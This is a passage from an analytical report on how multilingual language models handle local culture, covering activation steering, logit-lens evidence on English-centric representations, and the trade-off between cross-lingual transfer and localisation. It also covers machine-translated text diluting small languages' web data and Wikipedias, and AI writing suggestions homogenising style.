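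| Country | No help | Country's own vector | General vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 44.1 | 84.1 |
| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 86.0 |

For Bangladesh, the country's own vector recovered about two thirds of the benefit of naming the country. The share was about two fifths for Russia and Turkey, and only an eighth for France. The general vector is more interesting for low-resource languages because a developer could build it without any data in the new language. It seems to make the model answer for the place the question's language comes from. But it may work partly by suppressing American answers, since the model would then give its next most likely answer, and the question's language already makes local answers more likely.

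These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the layer and steering strength that worked best for each country. The gains were also small on the questions closest to real cultural knowledge. On the two-option version of CulturalBench, steering raised the score from 75.2% to between 76.9% and 78.4%, compared with 86.0% when the prompt named the country.

For open-ended writing, steering kept responses more varied than naming the country. GPT-4o also judged the steered responses more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, and less stereotyped in every language except French. Several of these differences are too small to trust. The largest was for Bengali, where GPT-4o rated the steered response more faithful in 46% of comparisons and the response that came from naming the country more faithful in 18%.

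The sample responses are less encouraging. When the team asked in English for a traditional dance and steered towards Bangladesh, Gemma described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Steering towards Turkey produced the dabke, a dance of Lebanon, Syria and their neighbours. Asked for a recipe with the Russian vector, Gemma gave one for borscht and labelled it Ukrainian. If vectors for whole countries can produce another country's culture, one for Sundanese culture could easily produce Javanese answers, and few people outside Indonesia would notice.

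Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. Al Ghussin and colleagues built vectors from ordinary sentences in each language instead of from prompts about places. On the competition version of BLEnD, the largest gain for any place was about 1.5 percentage points, and scores for some places fell. Random vectors changed almost nothing on average, so the language vectors did have an effect, but it wasn't reliably useful. A vector for Spanish also can't distinguish Mexico from Ecuador. *YaPO* (2026) reports better results from vectors learned from preferred answers, and finds that vectors made by simple averaging can harm long responses. Developers can also combine cultural steering with steering towards English, as *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) does after bringing a model's languages closer together.

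Steering also requires access to the model's internal workings. A school in Guinea could steer a small open model, but not a commercial assistant unless the company offered the option.

### Whether models work in English

Some people attribute the foreign outlook to a model working in English and translating its answer only at the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English.

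A model normally turns the output of its last layer into a probability for each possible next token. Wendler and colleagues applied the same conversion to the middle layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. In one prompt, they listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur*. The model correctly produced the Chinese word for flower, but the middle layers gave the English "flower".

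The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers. In tests of translation into Chinese, the first 40 layers produced no sensible words. English words dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese words dominated in the last ten. In tests with French, German and Russian, English words similarly appeared before words in the target language.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that it translates from English, since most of what a middle layer represents has no effect on which word the logit lens shows. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) goes further and argues that models make their decisions in a space close to English, whatever the language of the question. The training data seems to determine which language appears in the middle layers. According to *Beyond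 English-Centric LLMs* (2024), those of a model trained with a focus on Japanese mainly show Japanese.

The amount of English that researchers find in a model's representations also depends on their method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same representations, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, first corrects each middle layer so that it resembles the last one. The third, a geometric method, maps where each language's sentences usually lie among a layer's possible representations, then checks which language's region a new representation falls into.

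The methods disagreed systematically, with the logit lens showing the most English. In Llama 3.1, it still found strong English in layers where the geometric method already pointed to the language of the question. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, the geometric method sometimes pointed to a third language that was neither English nor the language of the question. The logit lens may exaggerate English because it applies the last layer's conversion to earlier layers, which the conversion wasn't made for. The tuned lens may understate English because it is trained to predict the final output. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which method is right, since nobody can observe a model's "true" internal language. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they did not include languages with very little text.

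Even if all the methods found English inside the model, that would not prove that the model has an English outlook. Kwasi Wiredu explained an Akan idea about truth while writing in English, and the model in the Basque experiment described earlier could use in English what it had learned from Basque text. Conversely, a model whose middle layers looked entirely Mongolian could still recommend the pen if its Mongolian training text consisted of translated American farming guides.

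An English-like middle layer more plausibly threatens distinctions than facts or values. If the model represents "elder brother" and "younger brother" as the same concept, it has lost a distinction that Mongolian speakers need. But seeing "brother" in the logit lens for both would not prove this, because the difference may lie in the part of the representation that the method ignores. Researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the final Mongolian word changes. The steering experiments changed representations in a similar way to study places. A vector computed from English prompts also produced more local answers in other languages, which suggests that the place a model assumes is partly separate from the language it is using.

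### Comparing a model's answers across languages

If a model knows some things better in Spanish and others better in English, it could in principle teach itself. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model. They had it write questions about various cultures and answer each one several times in English and in the local language. They then measured how closely the answers within each language agreed:

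consistency = average similarity over all pairs of answers in that language

The method treats the language with the more consistent answers as the better source. It takes the most typical answer in that language, translates it and trains the model to give that answer in the other language. The model also critiques its weaker answer as part of the training. No person supplies or checks the answers.

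On BLEnD, the average score for questions in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. The average for questions in local languages barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%, and scores fell in all four African and Asian languages below.

| Questions about | In English, before | In English, after | In the local language, before | In the local language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 52.7 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
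| West Java (Sundanese) | 37.6 | 45.2 | 28.6 | 25.1 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 35.4 | 38.9 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 42.6 | 47.4 | 16.6 | 13.4 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 40.7 | 44.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The method therefore improved answers for a tourist asking about West Java in English but made them worse for a Sundanese speaker. Soegeng and colleagues blame the lack of data. Of the 5,007 cultural training examples, only one was about West Java and one about Assam, while 1,269 were about Spain and Mexico.

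Some of the improvement in English probably did not come from recovering cultural knowledge. Scores rose by two or three points for the United States and Britain, although none of the cultural examples were about either country. Training on answers chosen at random instead of by consistency still raised the English average by 2.3 points. Choosing them by consistency added about three more.

The "before" scores help show whether knowledge is missing or unused. Llama answered 40.7% of the questions about Ethiopia correctly in English but only 4.2% in Amharic. The model had a fair amount of knowledge about Ethiopia but could hardly use Amharic, so improving its Amharic would help an Ethiopian user more than adding facts about Ethiopia. The pattern was reversed for Spain, and the model had knowledge about the country that it used in Spanish but not in English.

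A model can also give the same wrong answer in every language. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that picks the most common answer across many languages. The answers it picked were correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A majority vote is especially risky for questions about local culture, because the model may make the same outsider's mistake in most of the languages.

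### Signs that knowledge is missing

People who think models already know enough can cite *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which analysed four million responses from 13 models. It found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but often failed to recall them, especially rare ones. Letting a model reason before answering recovered some of these facts. However, the test covered general facts, and results for facts that appear on many English pages are a poor guide to whether a model has stored a fact that appears on a single page in Sundanese.

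*Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) looked at facts of the second kind. Its questions used information found in Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedia pages but not in the Mandarin and German editions. Models consistently failed to answer without help. They did better when the prompt included the relevant text, and better still when a translator had turned the Cantonese text into Mandarin. The models could use the facts when the prompt supplied them, so the facts were probably missing, or at least too weakly stored to recall.

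Chen and colleagues found similar evidence with their native-speaker questions. Asking a model repeatedly, asking how confident it was and letting it search the general web did not reliably close the gaps between cultures. More relevant training data seemed to help. A small model developed for French answered 13.1% of the French questions correctly, compared with 3.6% for a general multilingual model of the same size. Both scores are low, and the models differ in more than their French training data.

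For languages with the least text, models may have little hidden knowledge to bring out. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* compared two tests of grammar. One checked whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, and the other asked the model for its judgement. In the best-documented languages, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 23 percentage points higher on the probability test, so it knew grammar that it couldn't state. In the languages with little or no data, the difference was less than four points, because the model was close to guessing on both tests. These tests didn't measure cultural knowledge, but a model that has seen too little of a language to learn its grammar has probably not learned much about its speakers from it either.

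Such a model could still know about the community from other languages, so a developer has to test it in those languages too. A team in Guinea could run a small test like the one suggested earlier, naming the place in each question and asking it several times in Susu and in French. If the model fails in both languages but answers correctly after reading a speaker's account, the team should record more speakers before spending money on prompts or steering.

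## Measuring what closer alignment between languages costs

Developers can strengthen transfer by training a model to represent the same meaning in similar ways across languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. If the erosion argument is right, closer alignment should improve a model's answers to questions that have the same answer everywhere and worsen its answers to questions whose answers vary by place. HyoJung Han, Sweta Agrawal and Eleftheria Briakou tested this prediction in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) and found both effects.

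### Two kinds of question

In *Rethinking Multilinguality*, a lecture on this and related work, Han (2026) gives an example of each kind. Everyone needs vitamin A to see in dim light, so a model that answers "vitamin A" in English but "vitamin E" in Greek has failed to transfer a fact. The right emergency number, however, depends on where the user lives. Given the options 119 (Korea), 100 (Greece) and 911 (United States), a model that picks 911 when asked in Greek has transferred too much.

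The team measured how alignment changed a model's accuracy on each kind of question:

transfer = accuracy on universal questions after alignment − accuracy before

localisation = accuracy on cultural questions after alignment − accuracy before

The team plotted transfer on the vertical axis and localisation on the horizontal axis, and called the result the transfer-localisation plane. A method that improved both would land in the upper right. If the erosion argument is right, methods should land in the upper left, where a model gains universal knowledge but gives fewer local answers. The team calls a loss of localisation "cultural erasure", which is much narrower than a community losing its culture.

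The universal questions came from Global MMLU, the translated exam questions described earlier, and the cultural ones from BLEnD, the test of everyday life. The team removed the country's name from the BLEnD questions, so only the language indicated which country was meant. A model asked in Greek for a common school cafeteria food, for example, had to choose the option that people in Greece had given.

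### Four ways to align a model

The experiment tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Three of the four methods train the model, and the fourth adjusts it while it answers.

The simplest method trains the model on English instructions and answers mixed with their translations. The training data doesn't mark which texts match, so any alignment is a side effect.

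Middle-layer alignment alternates instruction training with an exercise in matching sentences to their translations. It uses a contrastive loss, a penalty that shrinks as a sentence's representation gets closer to that of its translation than to those of other sentences. In its standard form, the penalty is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*h*ₛ, *h*ₜ) / τ) / Σᵥ exp(sim(*h*ₛ, *h*ᵥ) / τ) ]

where *h*ₛ represents the sentence and *h*ₜ its translation, *v* runs over all the candidate translations, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose an English sentence has a similarity of 0.6 to its Greek translation and 0.5 to each of two unrelated Greek sentences. With τ at 0.1, the loss is 0.55. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.09.

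Cross-lingual optimisation trains the model to prefer the Greek answer over the English one when the question is in Greek, and the reverse when the question is in English. Because the two answers are translations of each other, the model learns to change the language of its answer but keep the content.

The fourth method, English steering, needs no training. At layer 20, it adds a steering vector that moves the representation of a Greek question towards that of the same question in English.

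None of these methods specifies which content should stay the same across languages and which should vary. If a question about the emergency number has the same representation in Greek and in English, the later layers have less information about which country the user probably lives in.

### Where each method landed

The table shows average accuracy across the six languages, as percentages, with the change from the unaligned model.

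| Method | Universal questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Translated instruction data | 59.7 (+0.9) | 46.9 (−0.7) |
| English steering | 59.1 (+0.3) | 47.0 (−0.6) |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 (+1.9) | 44.3 (−3.4) |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2 (+2.3) | 44.9 (−2.7) |

Middle-layer alignment raised the model's score on universal questions by 2.3 points but lowered its score on cultural questions by 2.7. Cross-lingual optimisation gained less on universal questions and lost more on cultural ones. Translated instruction data hardly changed either score. All four methods improved universal scores and reduced cultural ones, which is consistent with the erosion argument.

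The three training methods lowered the cultural score in every language, but by very different amounts. The Chinese score never fell by more than a point, while the Arabic score fell by 7.2 points under cross-lingual optimisation and the Greek score by 6.1 under middle-layer alignment. Models replaced at least some of the correct answers with American or British ones. About 40% of the cultural questions had such an option, and models chose it more often as alignment training went on.

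Alignment may harm cultural performance more than these scores indicate. Zhang and colleagues showed that cultural scores also depend on command of the language, so if alignment improved the model's Greek, its cultural score should have risen along with its universal score. The change in the cultural score fell short of the change in the universal score by 5.0 points for middle-layer alignment, 5.3 for cross-lingual optimisation and 1.6 for translated instruction data. This correction is rough because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on the other.

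The results also call for caution because the experiment used only one model. Each language had around 20,000 cultural questions, but these were variations on about 500 original ones, so losses of 0.6 or 0.7 points are weak evidence. The larger losses are harder to dismiss, but alignment itself may not have caused them. A model can also pick up foreign habits from translated answers, whether or not its representations of different languages move closer together. English steering, which uses no translated answers, had the smallest loss of the four.

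### Steering two layers at once

To find out whether the lost knowledge was still in the model, the team built a second vector from questions with and without the country's name, as Veselovsky and colleagues had done. This vector raised the cultural score of the model trained on translated instructions by only 1.2 points at layer 20, but by 7.6 points at layer 28.

The team had chosen layer 28 by testing different layers on a separate set of questions. English steering worked best at layer 20 and local steering at layer 28, possibly because of how the directions of the two vectors changed with depth. In shallower layers they lay nearly along the same line, so pushing the model towards the local context also moved it towards or away from English. At layer 28 they were nearly perpendicular, and pushing along one had little effect on the other.

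*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. Answers typical of the country associated with the question's language became much more common around layers 22 to 25 of the model's 32.

Han's team therefore combined the two vectors in what they call surgical steering:

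at layer 20, *h* becomes *h* + γ*v*(English)

at layer 28, *h* becomes *h* + γ*v*(local)

Here *h* is the model's representation and γ sets the strength of the push. These are the average scores on cultural questions:

| Model | No steering | Local steering at layer 28 | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 47.6 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Translated instruction data | 46.9 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 44.3 | 51.9 | 50.9 |

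On universal questions, the models steered with both vectors did slightly better than without steering. Steering also seems to have repaired the model trained with cross-lingual optimisation, which kept its gain in transfer and now did better on cultural questions than the original model.

But local steering helped the unaligned model just as much. It raised all three scores by about 7.6 points, so the gap between the unaligned model and the one trained with cross-lingual optimisation stayed at 3.4 points. With both vectors, the gap widened to 4.5 points. Steering brought out knowledge that even the unaligned model had not been using, but on average it did not reverse the loss from alignment.

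The averages hide some recovery in the two languages where cross-lingual optimisation had done the most damage. Local steering narrowed the gap from 7.2 to 4.4 points in Arabic and from 3.7 to 1.7 in Greek, but widened it in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese and Korean. Surgical steering also made models choose the American or British option less often, by up to 4 percentage points, but the steered unaligned model still chose it 30.2% of the time, more than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

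### Whether the rest is gone for good

Steering could not bring the aligned models up to the level of the steered original, so the team concluded that alignment had permanently destroyed some cultural nuance. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows only that one method failed to recover the answers.

The method may also have suited some models better than others. The team chose two layers by testing the model trained on translated instructions, then used the same two for the other models. Cross-lingual optimisation and middle-layer alignment had pulled the languages together most strongly in the deeper layers, including layer 28, so local steering might work better at other layers in those models. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the best layer can vary even within one model. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering worked best at layer 2 or 3 for multiple-choice questions and at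 layer 7 or 8 for short answers, depending on the prompt. Their vectors represented languages rather than places, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single pair of layers.

A different kind of steering might also recover more. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's representations into many features that people can often interpret. They then steered with a combination of the features that carried cultural information. This produced rarer cultural concepts than prompting alone, and it still helped when the prompt already contained cultural context. The method would be worth trying on the aligned Gemma models, since rare concepts are probably the first to disappear.

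The simplest check is to add the country's name to the question. If an aligned model answers as well as the original model once the question includes "in Greece", alignment has changed only what the model assumes about the user. If it still does worse, its knowledge has become weaker or harder to retrieve.

Resck and colleagues ran a test of this kind with another training method. They wanted to fix cases where a model's answer doesn't reflect the information it has about the user, for example when it names Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish to the same British person. They asked a model each question in eight languages, took the most common answer and trained the model to prefer it in all eight. The training questions were about everyday culture and named no country, so the method directly trained the model to give uniform answers on the subjects where such answers are most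 likely to be wrong.

They then tested the models on BLEnD's original questions, which name the country. Qwen2.5-3B changed by only 0.3 points. Gemma 2 27B lost 1.6 points on countries represented in the training data and 2.4 on others, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.8 and 5.5 points, respectively. A changed assumption about where the user lives can't explain Llama's loss, because the questions named the country. A gentler version of the training avoided most of the loss, but this doesn't show that a model already damaged can recover.

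More reassuringly, they found that the trained models did not pick up the preference for the United States in the answers that the method selected for training. Those answers favoured the United States by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the original models had, but no country's share of the trained models' answers moved by more than 1.2 points.

To show that a model had lost knowledge, researchers would have to try several ways of getting the model to produce it, then briefly retrain the model on a few local facts. If the model quickly improved on local facts outside that data, it had probably kept the knowledge all along.

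### Other tests of the trade-off

No one appears to have exactly replicated the experiment on the transfer-localisation plane. The closest study, by Qi and colleagues, compared several ways of making a model's answers more consistent across languages. The most reliable method trained models to rank the possible answers to a question in the same order in every language. When the researchers trained on English and one other language at a time, this method raised consistency by 6 to 16 points on the kind of task used for training.

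They found no systematic loss on GeoMLAMA, a small test of facts that differ between places. On BLEnD, with the country's name removed and no answer options, accuracy in languages other than English fell for most combinations of model and training data. Qwen2.5 and Aya never lost much more than half a point. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model that Han's team used. The loss from alignment may therefore depend on the model, and a result from Gemma alone could overstate it.

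The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because alignment in Qi's experiments hardly spread beyond the training task. Models trained on factual statements gained almost nothing on exam questions, and on GeoMLAMA their consistency rose by less than five points. A method that barely changes how a model handles cultural questions can't harm its answers much, but it doesn't transfer much knowledge either.

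Qi's team had trained only on questions with the same answer everywhere. They also found that a simple classifier could tell such questions from cultural ones, using either the questions' wording or the model's internal representations. This suggests that a developer could limit the damage by leaving cultural questions out of alignment training. But the classifier may have relied on superficial clues such as names, and the researchers don't claim that the models understand the difference.

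High consistency can also be worthless, and a developer who measures nothing else could mistake a failure for a success. One method that Qi's team tested raised Aya's consistency on exam questions by 26.5 points and lowered its accuracy by 27.2, because the model had begun to choose nearly the same letter every time.

*Location Not Found* examined a more common kind of training by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. In every model family it tested, instruction training made American answers more common in languages other than English. One model answered "911" when asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112.

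Much of this increase came from models listing more answers. Across 32 models, 17.5% of responses gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. Adding an American answer is irritating but mostly harmless, but replacing the local one could be dangerous in an emergency. A multiple-choice test like the one Han's team used cannot distinguish the two, because the model has to pick one option.

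### Which answer counts as local

The localisation axis depends on which country is chosen to represent each language. Han's team counted only answers from Spain as correct in Spanish and only those from Algeria as correct in Arabic. Most Spanish speakers live in the Americas, so a model that moved from Spanish to Mexican answers would lose points even though its answers would suit more of its users.

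Even if a localisation score counted answers from every Spanish-speaking country, a model could score well and still rarely give a Honduran answer. *Location Not Found* accepted answers from 20 Spanish-speaking places and found that models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Scores for a regional language spoken in several countries, such as Hausa, would have the same limitation.

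A speaker may also want an answer from another country. A Greek student in Boston who asks for an emergency number in Greek needs 911, and a Mongolian herder may ask about her ewe because the chant has failed and she wants to know what farmers do abroad. Resck and colleagues think a model should follow what users say about themselves, and adapt to the language of the question only when they say nothing. On this view, some of what counts as a loss on the plane would be good service, and the best response to an unclear question would often be to ask where the user is.

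### Languages with little text

None of the six languages is low-resource, and no study appears to have placed a language with very little text on the transfer-localisation plane. The nearest evidence comes from Soegeng and colleagues, whose self-training method made answers on BLEnD worse in Sundanese, Hausa, Assamese and Amharic. It also lowered accuracy on Global MMLU by 1.4 points across 15 languages. If these two tests are treated as the plane's axes, the method falls in the lower left for the four languages, with a loss on both. But the questions in their version of BLEnD named the country, so the drop on that test is a loss of accuracy rather than of localisation in Han's sense.

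The results for Greek or Korean are a poor guide to how alignment would affect a model's handling of Susu. A model that is weak in Susu can gain more from English, and it may have hardly any local knowledge to lose. The risk is greater for a developer who has already paid speakers for native text, because later alignment could weaken what the model learned from it. Repeating a small test written by speakers after every round of training would reveal any such loss.

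The plane also doesn't show how much a loss on one axis matters compared with a gain on the other. If Aissatou mainly wants medical information in Susu, two more correct answers in a hundred could outweigh several mistakes about school meals. But a school that wants an assistant to help children write about their own village might prefer the unaligned model.

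## Checking what the model does to the community's own writing

If children write about their village with an assistant's help and their school puts the stories online, those stories may become training data for later models. If the assistant wrote most of the sentences, a model trained on them will learn partly from a machine's version of the language. Cross-lingual transfer makes this more likely because it lets models write pages of text in languages whose speakers have put very little online.

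### How a few thousand pages can take over

This feedback can happen without anyone planning it. Someone uses a model to write or translate a page and publishes it, a web crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a new model on the collected text. The developer may mistake the page for a speaker's own writing, whereas developers who deliberately train on translated text know that it is translated.

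A small language is more exposed because of simple proportions. If a language has *n* pages by speakers and *m* pages by machines, then

machine share = *m* / (*n* + *m*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose speakers have written 2,000 pages and somebody adds 3,000 machine-translated pages of the same length. Machine translations then make up 60% of the text. In a language with 10 million pages written by speakers, the same 3,000 would make up 0.03%.

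Now suppose that words with no close equivalent in English make up 10% of native text and 4% of the translations. In the mixture they make up 6.4%. A model that copied these proportions exactly would do no further damage, because its own pages would also contain 6.4%. But models tend to favour common patterns. If each new model uses such words only 80% as often as its training text does, and people publish 3,000 pages from each, the share keeps falling:

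| Text available | Share of distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Native pages only | 10% |
| With 3,000 translated pages | 6.4% |
| With 3,000 pages from a model trained on that mixture | 5.9% |
| With 3,000 more from the next model | 5.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the first batch of translations, but new native writing can reverse it. If speakers had written another 2,000 pages while the first model produced its 3,000, the share would have risen to 6.7%.

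Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it will affect low-resource communities earliest and most severely, because synthetic text can more easily outnumber their real text and many of their words and views are already rare in the data. Jarvis and colleagues also expect machine-made text to grow with a country's population, while native text online depends more on money. They worry that communities will publish synthetic text just to stay visible in the data, and so contaminate the training text in their own languages.

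Jarvis and colleagues have little direct evidence. In a preliminary test with GPT-2, an old model trained almost entirely on English, adding generated sentences made several languages look more alike. Swedish and Polish, which are not low-resource languages, were affected most. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that severe collapse has mostly appeared in experiments with small datasets, and that some models stabilise after several rounds. They reply that reassuring estimates assume plenty of real text, which many languages lack. The dilution in the first step of the illustration requires only that the translations differ from native writing, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

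### How much web text comes from machines

The most cited figures come from Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took pairs of matching sentences from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020 and grouped the ones that were translations of each other. The result was 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups that covered at least three languages. This percentage applies only to sentences with a known translation, and most sentences on the web have none.

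The average translated sentence existed in 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text, and in 8.6 for the ten with the least. Sentences that existed in many languages also tended to be translated worse. Those in eight or more languages averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality score, compared with 74.5 for those in two. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the widely translated text, and that such text made up a large part of everything online in lower-resource languages.

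Much of the translated text was not worth translating. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by subject and found that conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of those translated into one other language and 40.1% of those translated into eight or more. The researchers traced a sample of the sentences translated into eight or more languages to articles on subjects such as six tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. A language can therefore end up with a lot of text that none of its speakers wrote or asked for.

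The conclusion about low-resource languages is partly an inference, because the quality comparison used only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The team also could not calculate, for the 36 languages with the least data, what share of all text had a translation. Machine translators didn't support most of the world's languages in 2020, so Susu probably had little machine-translated text then. As transfer helps translation tools support more languages, those languages become exposed to it too.

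A recent study of Yiddish, which has about a million speakers, provides a direct count. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web text:

| Type of page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
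| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

In the whole of mC4, which has 6.6 billion pages, 42,765 pages would be less than one in 150,000.

Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. These words made up 10.2% of the text on native pages and 3.6% on machine-translated ones. Katz and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 8B translate 5,287 English sentences whose Yiddish originals were by native writers. Hebrew-origin words made up 6.2% of the content words in the originals and 1.6% in Llama's versions. Llama often used a Germanic word instead, even for "family" and "face". The result was usually understandable but sounded less like Yiddish.

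They suggest that Llama learned this from machine-translated pages, but they cannot confirm it because Llama's training data is not public. Llama may instead have carried over vocabulary from German, which is far more common in its training data. In that case, the cause would be transfer itself rather than polluted data. Either way, if people publish Llama's Yiddish, the next model will be trained on even fewer Hebrew-origin words.

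The latest figures for text from language models show the opposite pattern, with a higher share in English than in other languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of detection programs. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages only in other languages. But the second figure combines all other languages, from German to Yiddish, and a few large ones dominate it. A small language could therefore have a much higher share with little effect on the average.

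### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia matters more to small languages than its size suggests, because it is often one of the few public collections of text in those languages and developers tend to trust it. But in the Greenlandic edition, for example, most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation tools had filled some of them with nonsense. Only one or two of the language's roughly 60,000 speakers had contributed over two decades.

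Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia on 12 September 2025. According to the decision quoted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete the machine-made text. The committee cited the risk of harm to Greenlandic, the lack of real users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It moved what was left to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps editions that are not ready to launch. Closing the edition stops it from growing but doesn't remove the articles from copies developers have already downloaded.

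Wikipedia editors have also acted against careless translation in general. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented information in their translations. Enforcing such rules requires editors who can read the language and have time to check, and the Greenlandic edition had one such editor.

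Small editions are not all like this. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) filtered text in the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles out of every edition except English. This removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the text, because many of the removed articles were very short. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, most of which came from bots. Yoruba lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the word for "reference".

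Yet 113 editions in the languages with the least data ranked in the top quality group, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. That may be too generous in some cases, because the filters check for repetition and foreign scripts and would pass a fluent, original page that made no sense.

Using a translation tool doesn't prove that an article is badly written either, since a Swahili speaker may have corrected the translation thoroughly before publishing it. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles and flagged 13.3% as probably made by bots or with Wikipedia's translation tool. For Swahili, it flagged 44 of 106. Removing the flagged articles hardly changed how differently the language editions presented religious topics.

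Native writing on Wikipedia can also add many scholarly sources. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the 35 non-English editions it covers cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition does not. If those editions became translations of the English one, later models would lose those citations.

### When people write with suggestions

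A model can also influence what a person writes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore.

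Indians who saw suggestions took about half of their final text from them, and Americans took about 42%. Average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

This could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both wrote more like GPT-4o. The team therefore compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not. Their pieces were 0.22 standard deviations more alike than those of the two unaided groups. Americans with suggestions moved towards unaided Indians by 0.12 standard deviations. So Indian writing shifted further towards American writing than the other way round, but the shift was small. Pieces also became more alike within each country.

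A simple program could identify a writer's country 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always naming the larger group. Emails contain few dishes or festivals, so this drop is evidence that the suggestions also affected how people wrote. The suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, so correcting Indian grammar was not the main way they made the groups harder to tell apart.

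The examples show the kind of cultural detail that disappeared. One unaided participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. A participant with suggestions wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but most Indian participants ignored it. Christmas appeared in 3 of 24 unaided pieces and 5 of 36 written with suggestions.

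The evidence for a shift is less certain than it appears from the reported statistics. The team compared every Indian piece with every American piece on the same topic, which gave almost 7,000 comparisons from 118 people. These are not independent, because each person's writing appears in dozens of them. The model is also old, and nobody checked whether participants kept the new style when they later wrote alone.

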